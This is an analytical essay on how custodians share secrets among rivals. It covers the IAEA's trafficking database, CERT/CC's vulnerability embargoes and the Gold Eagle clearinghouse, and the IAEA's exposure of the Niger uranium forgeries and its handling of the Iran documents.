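The tampered electricity model needed a custodian whose staff could read a technical file and judge what each recipient might infer from it. The trafficking database mostly avoids this kind of judgement. C filters the information by choosing what to write in each part, and the IAEA then applies a fixed rule to each class of recipient. This takes little work, and C can predict what each recipient will see before it reports anything. The drawback is that nobody at the agency decides that D needs a particular sentence from Part 2 and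 asks C to release it.

Suppose that three weeks later D's police find the van at a scrapyard with the device unopened, and the arrested thieves wanted only the van. C updates its report to show the recovery and moves the theft to Group III. C no longer needs to hide the tap, so it can lift the restriction and let other states learn from the mistake with the alarm.

### What recipients may do with a report

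Everything the IAEA distributes from the database is for official use only. A point of contact should pass it only to officials who need it for nuclear security work, and tell them about the restriction. A state should not publish another state's data without that state's consent.

States further divide the material among domestic recipients. The Canadian authorities, for example, send Group I and II incidents mostly to police, intelligence and border officers. A smaller set of recipients gets all three groups and looks for lessons in them.

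Two requests for information in Britain show how officials apply the rule that a state may publish its own reports but should not publish anyone else's. Someone asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear regulator, for everything it had submitted to the database since 2015. In ONR's *IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database* (2026), the regulator replied that it had submitted nothing. The Home Office, Britain's point of contact, sometimes sends the regulator information from the IAEA, but had said that this was "not for onward transmission". Then in September the Home Office gave Pashby a list of the eight incidents that Britain had reported since 2015.

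The rule depends on officials in up to 145 governments following it, and the IAEA can't discipline them. The agency classifies the database's contents as "Restricted Information", a category for material whose disclosure could be undesirable or "cause inconvenience and embarrassment", which suggests that it doesn't expect the database to hold the most serious secrets. It keeps confidential documents elsewhere, which seems wise because hundreds of people are authorised to read the website.

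### Slow reports

The database's terms of reference encourage states to report an incident within 24 hours if possible. The IAEA concedes that this is "rarely accomplished in practice".

Reporting takes time because C's point of contact has to hear about the van, check the facts, agree with the police on what to disclose and perhaps get clearance from a superior. Prosecutors may also hold back details until a trial is over. The agency formally allows a delay for minor Group III incidents, which states can report in a batch every three months.

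States report some incidents years late. They reported 236 in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, and the agency attributed the increase mainly to retrospective reporting. The British list includes the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, whom assassins poisoned with polonium-210 in London in 2006, but dates it to 2016. Pashby suggests this may be because a public inquiry reported on the murder that year.

A report that arrives after a month is too late to help a customs officer stop a shipment at the border. It can still help someone identify an unfamiliar device later by its markings or a photograph, and analysts can still use it to look for patterns. The database is much more useful as a shared record than as a warning system, and the IAEA doesn't present it as a warning system.

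### Silent states

Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any of the 236 incidents in 2025. The number of reporting states has changed little in recent years. It was 36 in 2019, according to NucNet's *Data shows 189 radioactive material incidents were beyond regulatory control in 2019* (2020), and 31 in 2023, according to NEI Magazine's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*.

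The database does not show why the other 111 states reported nothing in 2025, so their silence does not prove that they were hiding something. A small country with a few hospital sources may have had nothing to report. Another may have lost material without noticing, or its police may not have told the point of contact. A government may also have known about an incident and kept quiet.

A state that reports often may simply be good at finding radioactive material. In 2024, states reported more contaminated manufactured goods than before. Elena Buglova, who directs the IAEA's nuclear security division, took this as a sign that some countries struggled to prevent illegal dumping, but also that detection equipment was working.

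Comparing a state's submissions with its own records can reveal missing reports. *Missing Radioactive Capsule in Western Australia and implications for the UK* (2023), by the British regulator ONR, lists nine losses, thefts and attempted thefts during transport in the financial years 2018/19 to 2021/22. The Home Office's list has only eight incidents of any kind since 2015, and one is the Litvinenko murder, so at least two of the regulator's nine must be missing from it.

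The Home Office may reasonably have thought some of the nine incidents too trivial to report, so the omissions do not prove that Britain acted against the purpose of the scheme. Four were attempts to steal vehicles carrying radioactive material, and another involved a sample so weakly radioactive that transport rules typically exempt such material. But the database covers attempted thefts, so the comparison shows that even a state with a functioning regulator and a regular point of contact leaves some incidents out.

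Independent counts provide a rougher check. Researchers tracking such incidents worldwide found 1,040 in 58 countries between 2013 and 2018, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. That is about 173 a year, close to the roughly 180 a year that states have typically reported to the IAEA since 2007. The similar totals are only mildly reassuring, because the two lists could contain quite different incidents. Someone with access to the database would have to compare them case by case to find out.

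### Why report at all?

Access to other states' reports gives states a good reason to join the database but little reason to report to it, since the 111 states that sent nothing in 2025 could still read what the other 34 had sent. Some states outside the scheme have reported incidents even though they get no access in return.

States that have lost dangerous material have a better reason to report it, because they want other countries to look out for it. The IAEA argues that reporting lost or stolen material makes recovery more likely. This is plausible, particularly if the thieves may cross a border, though slow reporting must weaken the effect.

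States also lose little by reporting. They face no penalty, the agency publishes no table of countries, and they can restrict access to the most awkward details. Often the government isn't at fault. About 68% of reported incidents probably involved no trafficking or malicious use, and many of these began when someone illegally threw away a radioactive source or a scrapyard found one in a load of metal.

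A government has more reason to stay silent if the report would incriminate the government itself, for example because soldiers had sold plutonium from a military store. It would be telling 144 others, and the agency's safeguards inspectors, about a serious failure of its own. Restricting Part 2 would not help much, because Part 1 would already contain the words "plutonium" and "theft". The database's thirty years of reports are good evidence that states will voluntarily share ordinary mishaps, but much weaker evidence that they would share their worst ones.

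## How does a software vulnerability coordinator share secrets among competitors?

The nuclear trafficking database depends on governments to report their own mishaps, but reports of software flaws often come from outsiders, such as independent researchers. They have no reason to protect the firm that made the mistake, so the firm can't keep a flaw secret just by staying silent. At best it gets time to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. Firms usually get that time through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC can act as the coordinator, a third party that manages the private reporting and repair of a flaw among several firms.

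### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free program that reads image files. A specially made picture can take over any device that opens it, and forty competing firms have built the program into their phones, cameras and hospital scanners. Using the phases in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the case would run like this:

1. Discovery: the researcher works out that an odd crash is really a security flaw.
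2. Reporting: the researcher privately tells the programmers who maintain the image reader.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the programmers reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: they write a fix, and the forty firms build it into their own products.
5. Public awareness: the firms release their updates and publish advisories, so that users know to install them.

The researcher can do all this without CERT/CC. CERT/CC considers taking a case when a vendor (the software's maker) has not replied for about two weeks, when the flaw affects too many vendors for one person to handle, or when the flaw could do national or worldwide damage. In the example, a lone researcher could hardly find the right engineer at each of forty firms.

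Disputes are another reason to call in a coordinator. A vendor may deny that a flaw matters, keep asking for more time or threaten to sue. CERT/CC suggests in its guide that a researcher facing a vendor with a history of legal threats could use a coordinator as a neutral third party or as a go-between who hides the researcher's name.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* accepts pseudonyms and has a box for comments that vendors will never see. But CERT/CC shares a researcher's contact details with vendors unless the researcher objects. The form also asks which tools the researcher used, and an unusual tool could identify them as surely as a name.

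CERT/CC first tries to verify the report, and may decline even a valid one if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors and plans to publish, typically 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. It helps test the fix and warns firms further down the supply chain. One or two weeks before publication, it normally shows the vendors and the researcher a draft of its public notice.

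The researcher who reports a flaw may publish it at any time, but neither the researcher nor the vendors can stop CERT/CC from publishing its own notice. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, although it will negotiate the date and moves faster if attackers are already using the flaw. A vendor that disagrees with the notice can add a statement, which CERT/CC prints word for word.

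*CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reports that CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule in October 2000. It argues that researchers who don't expect a flaw to be published responsibly often publish it themselves to force vendors to act. The deadline also gives CERT/CC influence over firms it cannot punish. Unlike the ICRC, which threatens publicity only as a last resort, CERT/CC sets a publication date at the start.

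### One room for all the rivals

CERT/CC used to hold a separate conversation with each vendor where it could. This protected secrecy because each firm learned only what CERT/CC told it. But an analyst handling the image flaw would have had to answer the same question up to forty times and remember which firm knew what. Letting the firms talk to each other in pairs would have been worse, because *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 780 for forty firms.

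CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* explains that this one-to-one relaying could not keep up as cases grew. Since 2020 the centre has used VINCE, a website where each case has its own private message board. CERT/CC invites the researcher and the vendors, who can then discuss the flaw and exchange files directly.

Everyone in a case can see the list of participants, all the posts, and each vendor's status and draft statement. A phone maker may therefore learn that a rival's phones are vulnerable and that the rival is behind on fixing them. A firm can message CERT/CC privately, but participants can't message each other privately on the platform, which makes it a little harder for a few large firms to settle matters among themselves.

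VINCE gives a small group almost everything about a single flaw, while the trafficking database gives more than 700 officials a short summary of every incident. CERT/CC applies the need-to-know principle mainly by choosing whom to invite, because engineers fixing the same program mostly need the same technical details.

VINCE also stores details of many unrepaired flaws in one place. CERT/CC concedes that it is a single point of failure and says it worries about losing the ability to coordinate if the site goes down, but a break-in could be worse. The centre is researching a protocol called Vultron that would let organisations exchange case information without depending on one central website.

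### How long can fifty firms keep a secret?

Everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret until publication, a period called an embargo. CERT/CC regards the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. CERT/CC warns that the chance of failure "grows dramatically" as more parties join.

The more parties a coordinator tells about a vulnerability, the more likely the secret is to leak before publication. Suppose each party has a 98% chance of keeping the secret until then, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* parties keep it is 0.98^*n*, which is about 0.82 for ten parties, 0.36 for fifty and 0.13 for a hundred. For a fifty-party embargo to hold nine times out of ten, each party would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

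Independence means that one party's leak does not change the chance of another's. Real leaks often have shared causes, such as a break-in at VINCE or a law that requires every firm in a country to report vulnerabilities to its government. If each party's risk stays at 2% but leaks tend to happen together, the embargo holds more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where one shared weakness causes every leak, the embargo is as likely to hold with fifty parties as with one.

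The formula also uses the same probability for every party, but adding one firm that keeps secrets only half the time would halve the chance of success, however careful the others were. The 98% is an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often each firm leaks.

CERT/CC recommends considering shorter embargoes for large cases. If the risk of a leak builds up evenly over time, halving the embargo raises the chance from 0.36 to 0.60 that all fifty parties keep the secret. Shorter embargoes hurt slow vendors, whose customers may have no fix when attackers read about the flaw. Inviting fewer firms also makes a leak less likely, but the firms left out get no time to prepare.

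Embargoes sometimes fail. eWeek reported that someone publicly posted the text of advisories that CERT/CC had sent in advance to selected vendors. The head of CERT/CC's vulnerability team concluded that a person with access had decided to make them public. Once a flaw is public or attackers are exploiting it, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo immediately and publishing whatever help is available. It doesn't recommend punishing suspected leakers, but participants are free to stop working with them.

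### Who heard about Meltdown and Spectre?

In January 2018 the public learned of Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of computer processors that could let a program read data belonging to other programs. Researchers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had discovered them. Alphabet twice extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline, finally to 9 January, but the news broke early, according to Digital Trends.

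Intel, whose processors had both flaws, had warned selected companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and two Chinese firms, the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba. It had not warned smaller cloud providers or the US government, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. The White House's top cybersecurity official said that even the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had not known. Intel said that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January but that the story came out before it could.

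Intel's decision to tell Lenovo and Alibaba is easy to defend under the need-to-know rule. Both had many machines to protect, and the flaws affected processors regardless of who owned them. Leaving out smaller cloud providers is harder to defend, because they had the same problem as Alibaba and no time to prepare. The American government also ran vulnerable computers, though it could do little to repair the processors.

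Some feared that Beijing had learned of the flaws through the Chinese firms. Alibaba called that suggestion "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a non-disclosure agreement covered the information, according to HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government*. Security experts knew of no evidence that anyone had misused the warning, but this is only mildly reassuring because attacks using these flaws leave few traces.

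### When a government must be told

A non-disclosure agreement offers much less protection if the law requires a firm to tell its government. In July 2021 three Chinese agencies published rules on software flaws, which took effect that September, according to *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The law firm Garrigues explains that suppliers of network products must report a flaw to a platform run by the industry ministry within two days of detecting it.

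Some of China's rules resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure. They restrict researchers from publishing details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. But a firm that joined a 45-day embargo on its first day would have to tell the ministry by the third day, giving the state about six weeks with an unrepaired flaw. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reported the Atlantic Council's conclusion that the information then reaches state-sponsored hackers.

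In late November 2021, an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program for recording computer activity, and first reported it privately to the foundation that maintains the program, as coordinated disclosure recommends. A month later, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for failing to report the flaw to the ministry promptly, according to the Atlantic Council.

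Foreign companies can face conflicting duties. The law firm Linklaters points out that the Chinese rule would cover the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups, which may also need to comply with US export controls on cybersecurity information. The rule's two-day deadline leaves them little time to satisfy both governments.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies advance details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025, hackers attacked organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the details. It then limited access for firms in countries where they must report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

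Microsoft now gives the affected firms a general written description of a flaw but no proof-of-concept code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Such code is a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Outsiders suspected a leak from the programme but did not prove one. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reported that Beijing denied any involvement in the SharePoint attacks.

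Microsoft based the restriction on a country's reporting law, so it didn't have to prove that any particular firm had leaked. The restriction also makes it harder for honest Chinese firms to protect their customers. A vague description may be less safe than it was in 2025, because hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

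A coordinator whose case involves a Chinese vendor has the same problem. If one of the forty firms with the flawed image reader is Chinese, inviting it to the message board probably also means informing the Chinese government. Leaving it out would expose everyone who owns its phones to the flaw, including many people outside China.

### Can a centre funded by Washington be neutral?

CERT/CC has a strong claim to neutrality between companies. Its host, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is a federally funded research and development center. Such centers must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and they generally may not compete with private industry. The law firm analysis *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes this structure as designed for holding sensitive data from government and industry. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards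 for vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors have "decades of trust built with CERT/CC".

CERT/CC's neutrality between states is much more doubtful. The US Defense Department sponsors the institute, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also funds CERT/CC's work, according to CERT/CC's *Acknowledgements*. K&L Gates warns that the institute owes its sponsor full disclosure of its affairs, which could conflict with a depositor's expectation of secrecy. CERT/CC's policy allows it to tell trusted parties, including "sponsors", about a flaw before publication if they can contribute to the solution. American investigators have also obtained research data from the institute by subpoena.

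In July 2026 the US government gave CERT/CC a part in Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover. Gold Eagle collects reports and sends selected ones to VINCE. The Treasury leads it, and under the order creating it, the Treasury was to consult the defence establishment through the NSA's director. In the White House (2026) announcement, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, praised Gold Eagle for "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain". The military connection may encourage an American power company to take part, but it gives Beijing strong reason to doubt that CERT/CC is neutral.

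None of this shows that CERT/CC has ever passed an unrepaired flaw to American spies. Still, although CERT/CC is a credible neutral between Apple and Samsung, it is not one between the United States and China. The two countries' systems do differ, since Gold Eagle is voluntary and the Chinese rule is not. But American firms may volunteer the same information that Chinese firms must report, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust CERT/CC would probably care more about who could read a report than about whether the law required it.

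Some of the government's work has since moved out of the university. On 17 September 2026, CISA launched VINCE-NT, a platform it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it there. CERT/CC still accepted reports through the old VINCE, and the day before the deadline it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), a notice about a flaw in several companies' products. The separation could make CERT/CC look more independent, although its reporting form is still labelled "Sponsored by CISA".

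### More flaws than people to fix them

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that a coordinator might have to handle. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. Google's analysis also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). In September, CISA stopped publishing its weekly list of new flaws while trying to help companies decide which of the many reports deserved attention (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

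AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the later phases. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris reported that developers had fixed only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard. She complained that the dashboard was out of date, so the true number of fixes may have been higher. People still did most of the checking and repairing, and volunteers maintain many of the free programs in which AI finds flaws.

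Moussouris doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts for a programme of Gold Eagle's size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months before anyone reviewed them. The institute planned to use AI to sort and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC. That should help with duplicates and obvious mistakes, but it won't get reluctant vendors to respond.

She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one system instead of a thousand. Industry has set up several alternatives, including Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, and Athena, run by the security firm Chainguard. Several smaller stores would limit the damage from any one break-in, but a vendor might receive reports of the same flaw from several coordinators with different deadlines.

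AI can also end an embargo without a leak, by helping outsiders find the flaw independently. When a second person reports a flaw, CERT/CC advises vendors to consider publishing sooner, because a flaw that two people have found may also be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose ten firms are each 98% likely to keep a secret, so that an embargo among them has about an 82% chance of holding. If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering the flaw during the embargo, that would fall to about 57%. A shorter embargo would reduce the risk of discovery, but it would also give overworked programmers less time to write the fix.

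## How can a custodian tell whether it has been lied to?

CERT/CC can often test a report of a software flaw by running the program. But many accusations between rivals concern something that happened in the past, and the only evidence is a document from the accuser. The accuser may have forged it, or someone else may have forged it to deceive the accuser.

In two well-known cases, the IAEA had to judge whether documents it had been given were genuine. In 2003 it took about a month to show that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were fake. From 2005 to 2015 it studied documents about alleged weapons research in Iran, but it couldn't let Iran examine all of them because the governments that supplied them had restricted their use.

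### The letters from Niger

In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to send Iraq several tons of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The information came from a foreign intelligence service. On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

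The documents themselves reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. An Italian journalist brought copies and asked the embassy to authenticate them, because her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. A State Department analyst grew suspicious almost at once, according to a 2004 report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee. The bundle included a plan for a joint military campaign against the major powers, organised through Niger's embassy in Rome and supposedly involving Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for eight years. The plan and the uranium papers carried the same embassy stamp, which the analyst called "funky". The State Department offered copies to other agencies, and a CIA officer apparently took a set and filed it in a vault.

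On 19 December 2002 the State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. Jacques Baute, the French scientist who led the IAEA's Iraq office, asked the United States for details on 6 January 2003, according to the Senate committee. But Seymour Hersh wrote in *Niger, lies and uranium* (Prospect, 2003) that the agency first asked in September 2002 and then pleaded for months.

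On 28 January President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. On 4 February American officials gave the IAEA electronic copies of the documents. They warned that they could not confirm the reports and had "questions regarding some specific claims". The talking points that the Senate committee quotes do not mention that a State Department analyst had called the deal a probable hoax three weeks earlier.

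The agency might have received only a summary. A CIA chronology, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, describes a note saying that officials could pass "the information" to Baute. The officials took this as permission to hand over the documents themselves, as the State Department had urged.

### What gave the forgers away

Baute needed only hours and a few Google searches to confirm that the documents were fakes, a reporter who had covered the story recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023). The errors included these:

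- A letter dated 10 October 2000 bore the signature of Allele Habibou as foreign minister. He had left office in 1989, according to Hersh, or even earlier according to CNN (2003). The letterhead belonged to a military government of the 1980s.
- A stamp on that letter showed that it had arrived on 28 September, twelve days before its date.
- The signature of Niger's president, Tandja Mamadou, was plainly not his. CNN's sources called it "childlike".
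- The president's letter cited the constitution of 12 May 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999.
- A letter dated 30 July 1999 referred to agreements that the two countries supposedly made a year later.

The deal was also implausible. It involved 500 tons of uranium, but a French company controlled Niger's two mines and had already sold their whole output to power companies in France, Japan and Spain.

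A checker could find most of these errors with a list of ministers, a copy of the constitution and a calendar. The CIA admits in its chronology that errors of format and grammar disappeared when the State Department translated the documents into English, so it helped to have the text in its original language. The IAEA didn't need to test the paper or ink, which it couldn't have done because it had only copies.

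According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency also questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, and both denied the deal. Iraq described an official's visit to Niger in February 1999, which it thought might have started the story. Inspectors compared the suspect papers with other correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that they were not genuine, and outside experts agreed. The agency gave the United States its analysis on 3 March. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic".

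American intelligence had much larger resources and had held the documents for four months. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* faults the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for not examining the documents carefully enough to see obvious problems. The CIA had little incentive to look, because its analysts thought they already had the text from the foreign intelligence service and did not regard the uranium reports as important to their case. Two of them noticed inconsistencies in January but did not want to publish doubts before finishing their own review.

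The case also shows how one forgery can look like several independent sources. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France had its own information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March 2003 the Americans learned that the French had based this information on the same documents. A custodian that receives similar warnings from three states therefore needs to know where each state got its information. Originator control makes that harder to find out, because a depositor may refuse to name its source or may have promised another government not to.

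### Had Iraq looked for uranium anyway?

ElBaradei's finding concerned the documents and the sale they described. He also told the Security Council that there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, but he promised to investigate any new evidence. A month later, the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) warned that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium.

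The Butler review, a British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, went further in July 2004, concluding that the government's claim was well founded. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence from several sources that they had gone there to acquire uranium. The review also noted, in a passage reproduced in Vernon Dent's *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005), that Iraq had bought ore from Niger in the late 1970s. Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so, in words quoted by The Washington Times (2004), "the fact of the forgery does not undermine it".

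The CIA also came to doubt the wider claim that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. In June 2003 it told its director that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude this. After the Butler report, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) rejected the claim too, pointing out that the forged documents had been the main evidence for it.

Butler's reasoning is valid, since a forgery discredits only the conclusions that depend on it. But outsiders could not check whether the British evidence was independent of the forgery. Some of it came from another government's intelligence service, according to the British MP Lynne Jones, and Britain did not publish it. The same papers might have misled that service, as they misled the French. Butler's committee saw secret material that its critics did not, so its view deserves some weight, but it is a weaker basis for an accusation than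 evidence the accused can examine.

### Why the war went ahead

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after ElBaradei's statement. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception* (2011), he wrote that the discovery of the forgery "made little impact".

One reason is that the American case for war did not depend on Niger. It included alleged chemical and biological weapons, which were outside the IAEA's remit, and other evidence of a nuclear programme. In its chronology, the CIA describes the uranium reports as inessential to its judgement that Iraq was rebuilding that programme. It wrote this after the embarrassment, when it had a motive to play the reports down. But the secretary of state, Colin Powell, had left them out of his speech to the Security Council on 5 February, a month before the exposure.

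Officials who believed the claim could also point to other evidence. On 8 March the DIA told the defence secretary that the IAEA had not seen all the American intelligence. The unseen intelligence included a report that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer had visited the warehouse in December and seen only bales of cotton, but he had no radiation detector and could not rule out that the bales hid something. The DIA was still citing the warehouse report in June.

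ElBaradei also told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They needed more time to be sure, but had to stop work on 17 March. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, wrote that it was never up to the inspectors to choose between war and peace. The United States and Britain invaded without the Security Council's explicit approval.

Faster checking would have helped only up to a point. If the embassy had sent the documents to Vienna in October 2002, the IAEA could probably have exposed them before Bush's January speech. But Congress authorised the use of force on 10 and 11 October, within two days of the journalist's visit to the embassy. Even when a custodian can show that evidence is false, it can't make the recipients change a decision they have other reasons for.

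### What made the exposure possible

The IAEA had the documents in their original language and staff who could check them. Baute stressed that experts should come from different countries and have overlapping skills, so that one person's bias does not decide the result. He also argued that having 137 member states made it easier for the agency to resist pressure from any one of them. He was defending his own office, but nothing found in Iraq after the invasion had contradicted its assessment.

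ElBaradei was also free to announce the result. He reported directly to the Security Council, and the United States, which had supplied the documents, had not forbidden him to discuss them with Iraq and Niger or to reveal that they were fakes. It probably had little reason to forbid this. The papers had come from a journalist whose source was trying to sell them, so disclosure did not obviously endanger an American spy.

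The forgers' carelessness helped too. A senior IAEA official told Hersh that the documents were so bad he could not imagine a serious intelligence agency producing them. The case is therefore weak evidence that the IAEA could detect a good forgery. A forger who looked up the foreign minister's name would have removed the most embarrassing mistake, and a custodian would then have needed evidence from other sources.

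### The documents Iran could not fully see

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that American intelligence had obtained the previous year, reportedly from a laptop computer. Other governments later supplied more. The material described three Iranian projects, which the agency called the "alleged studies":

- converting uranium into "green salt", a compound made on the way to the gas used for enrichment;
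- testing high explosives and detonators of a kind that could set off a nuclear bomb;
- redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile so that it could carry a new payload, which the agency thought was quite likely nuclear.

In August 2007 Iran agreed to review the documents and give its assessment, and the IAEA agreed to give Iran access to the ones the agency held. The agency could only partly keep this promise. It showed Iran some of the material in early 2008, but reported that May that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. The agency had seen other documents but wasn't allowed to keep them, so it couldn't show them to Iran.

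Iran replied that the documents were forgeries. It argued that anyone can fabricate an electronic file, that genuine secret papers would carry classification marks and seals, and that nobody can properly answer an accusation without seeing the evidence. Its written response ran to 117 pages. Iran did not dispute that some details in the documents were accurate, but said the work was for civilian or conventional military uses.

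The suppliers had good reasons for their restrictions. A document can reveal who stole it, especially if only a few engineers received a copy. A full file would also have shown Iran what foreign governments knew and what they did not, so that it could clean up the suspected buildings and prepare innocent explanations. Even without every page, Iran could have let inspectors interview the engineers named in the material or visit their workshops, but it refused many such requests.

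The IAEA agreed with parts of both arguments. ElBaradei asked the suppliers to let it share more with Iran and complained that their restrictions made detailed discussions harder. He conceded in 2009 that the agency had limited means of authenticating the documents on its own. But he insisted that Iran had to address them, because they seemed to come from several sources at different times and were detailed and generally consistent.

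Under ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, the agency compared the documents with its own investigations, information from more than ten governments and statements by Iran. In November 2011 it called the information "overall, credible". Four years later it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It also concluded that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills.

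This method could establish that weapons research probably took place, even without proof that every page was genuine. Agreement among sources is useful evidence only if the sources are independent, as the French mistake over Niger shows. The IAEA was better placed in Iran because it gathered some of its evidence itself. But Iran could not test the restricted material, and anyone who distrusted the suppliers had to rely on the agency's judgement of it.

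### Can the accused answer without exposing the source?

An accused party is often the best judge of whether a document is authentic, because it knows its own stamps, job titles and filing habits. It also has the strongest motive to lie about them. A custodian can get round this by asking for records it can check. The IAEA could compare the letters with other correspondence from Niger's government, so it did not have to take Niger's word that they were fake.

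The Yugoslavia tribunal had a rule for a similar conflict. A government could give prosecutors confidential information as a lead, and they could not disclose it without that government's consent. They could use the lead to find new evidence. But they could not use the original information at trial without first disclosing it to the accused, so the government had to choose between keeping it secret and letting it be used as evidence.

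A custodian could adopt the same rule when it accepts a deposit. Suppose A's file on the tampered electricity model blamed engineers working for B's government, and the evidence was a memo from A's informant. If A refused to let B see the memo, the custodian could still ask B for staff lists and access records, without saying why it wanted particular ones. If those records confirmed the story, the custodian could accuse B based on them and let B reply. If they didn't, it could still warn everyone about the fault without blaming B.

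This rule would let some guilty parties escape, because B could refuse to hand over its records and A might have no other proof it could safely show. A custodian could report B's refusal, as the IAEA does when a state blocks its inspectors, without treating it as proof of guilt. Some depositors would dislike the rule and keep their evidence to themselves. But a custodian that accused states based on files they could not see would soon lose their cooperation, and with it the records it needs to detect later forgeries. Encrypting the files would not solve the problem, because a computer can process a forged memo just as well as a real one.

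## Who may work for the custodian, and can a state refuse them?

The IAEA itself chose the experts, from several countries, who helped it expose the Niger letters as forgeries. But a state that hands over secrets usually wants a say in who reads them, especially if the reader might be a citizen of its rival.

### Whom international staff work for

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 requires the UN to recruit mainly for efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard for hiring from as many parts of the world as possible.

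Article VII of the IAEA's Statute has nearly the same rules, but the agency must also consider what each member contributes, which gives the largest contributors an argument for more posts. The article also contains the agency's lasting ban on disclosing secrets.

A determined government can get round these rules. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973. By his own later account, he took instructions from Moscow, and for more than two years before he defected in 1978, he also secretly passed information to the CIA. Both activities broke Article 100.

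Governments have also tried to control which of their own citizens an organisation may hire. From 1953 until a federal court stopped the programme in 1986, the United States investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN or applied to work there. An official who needs a government's approval to get or keep a job has a reason to please that government, whatever the Charter requires.

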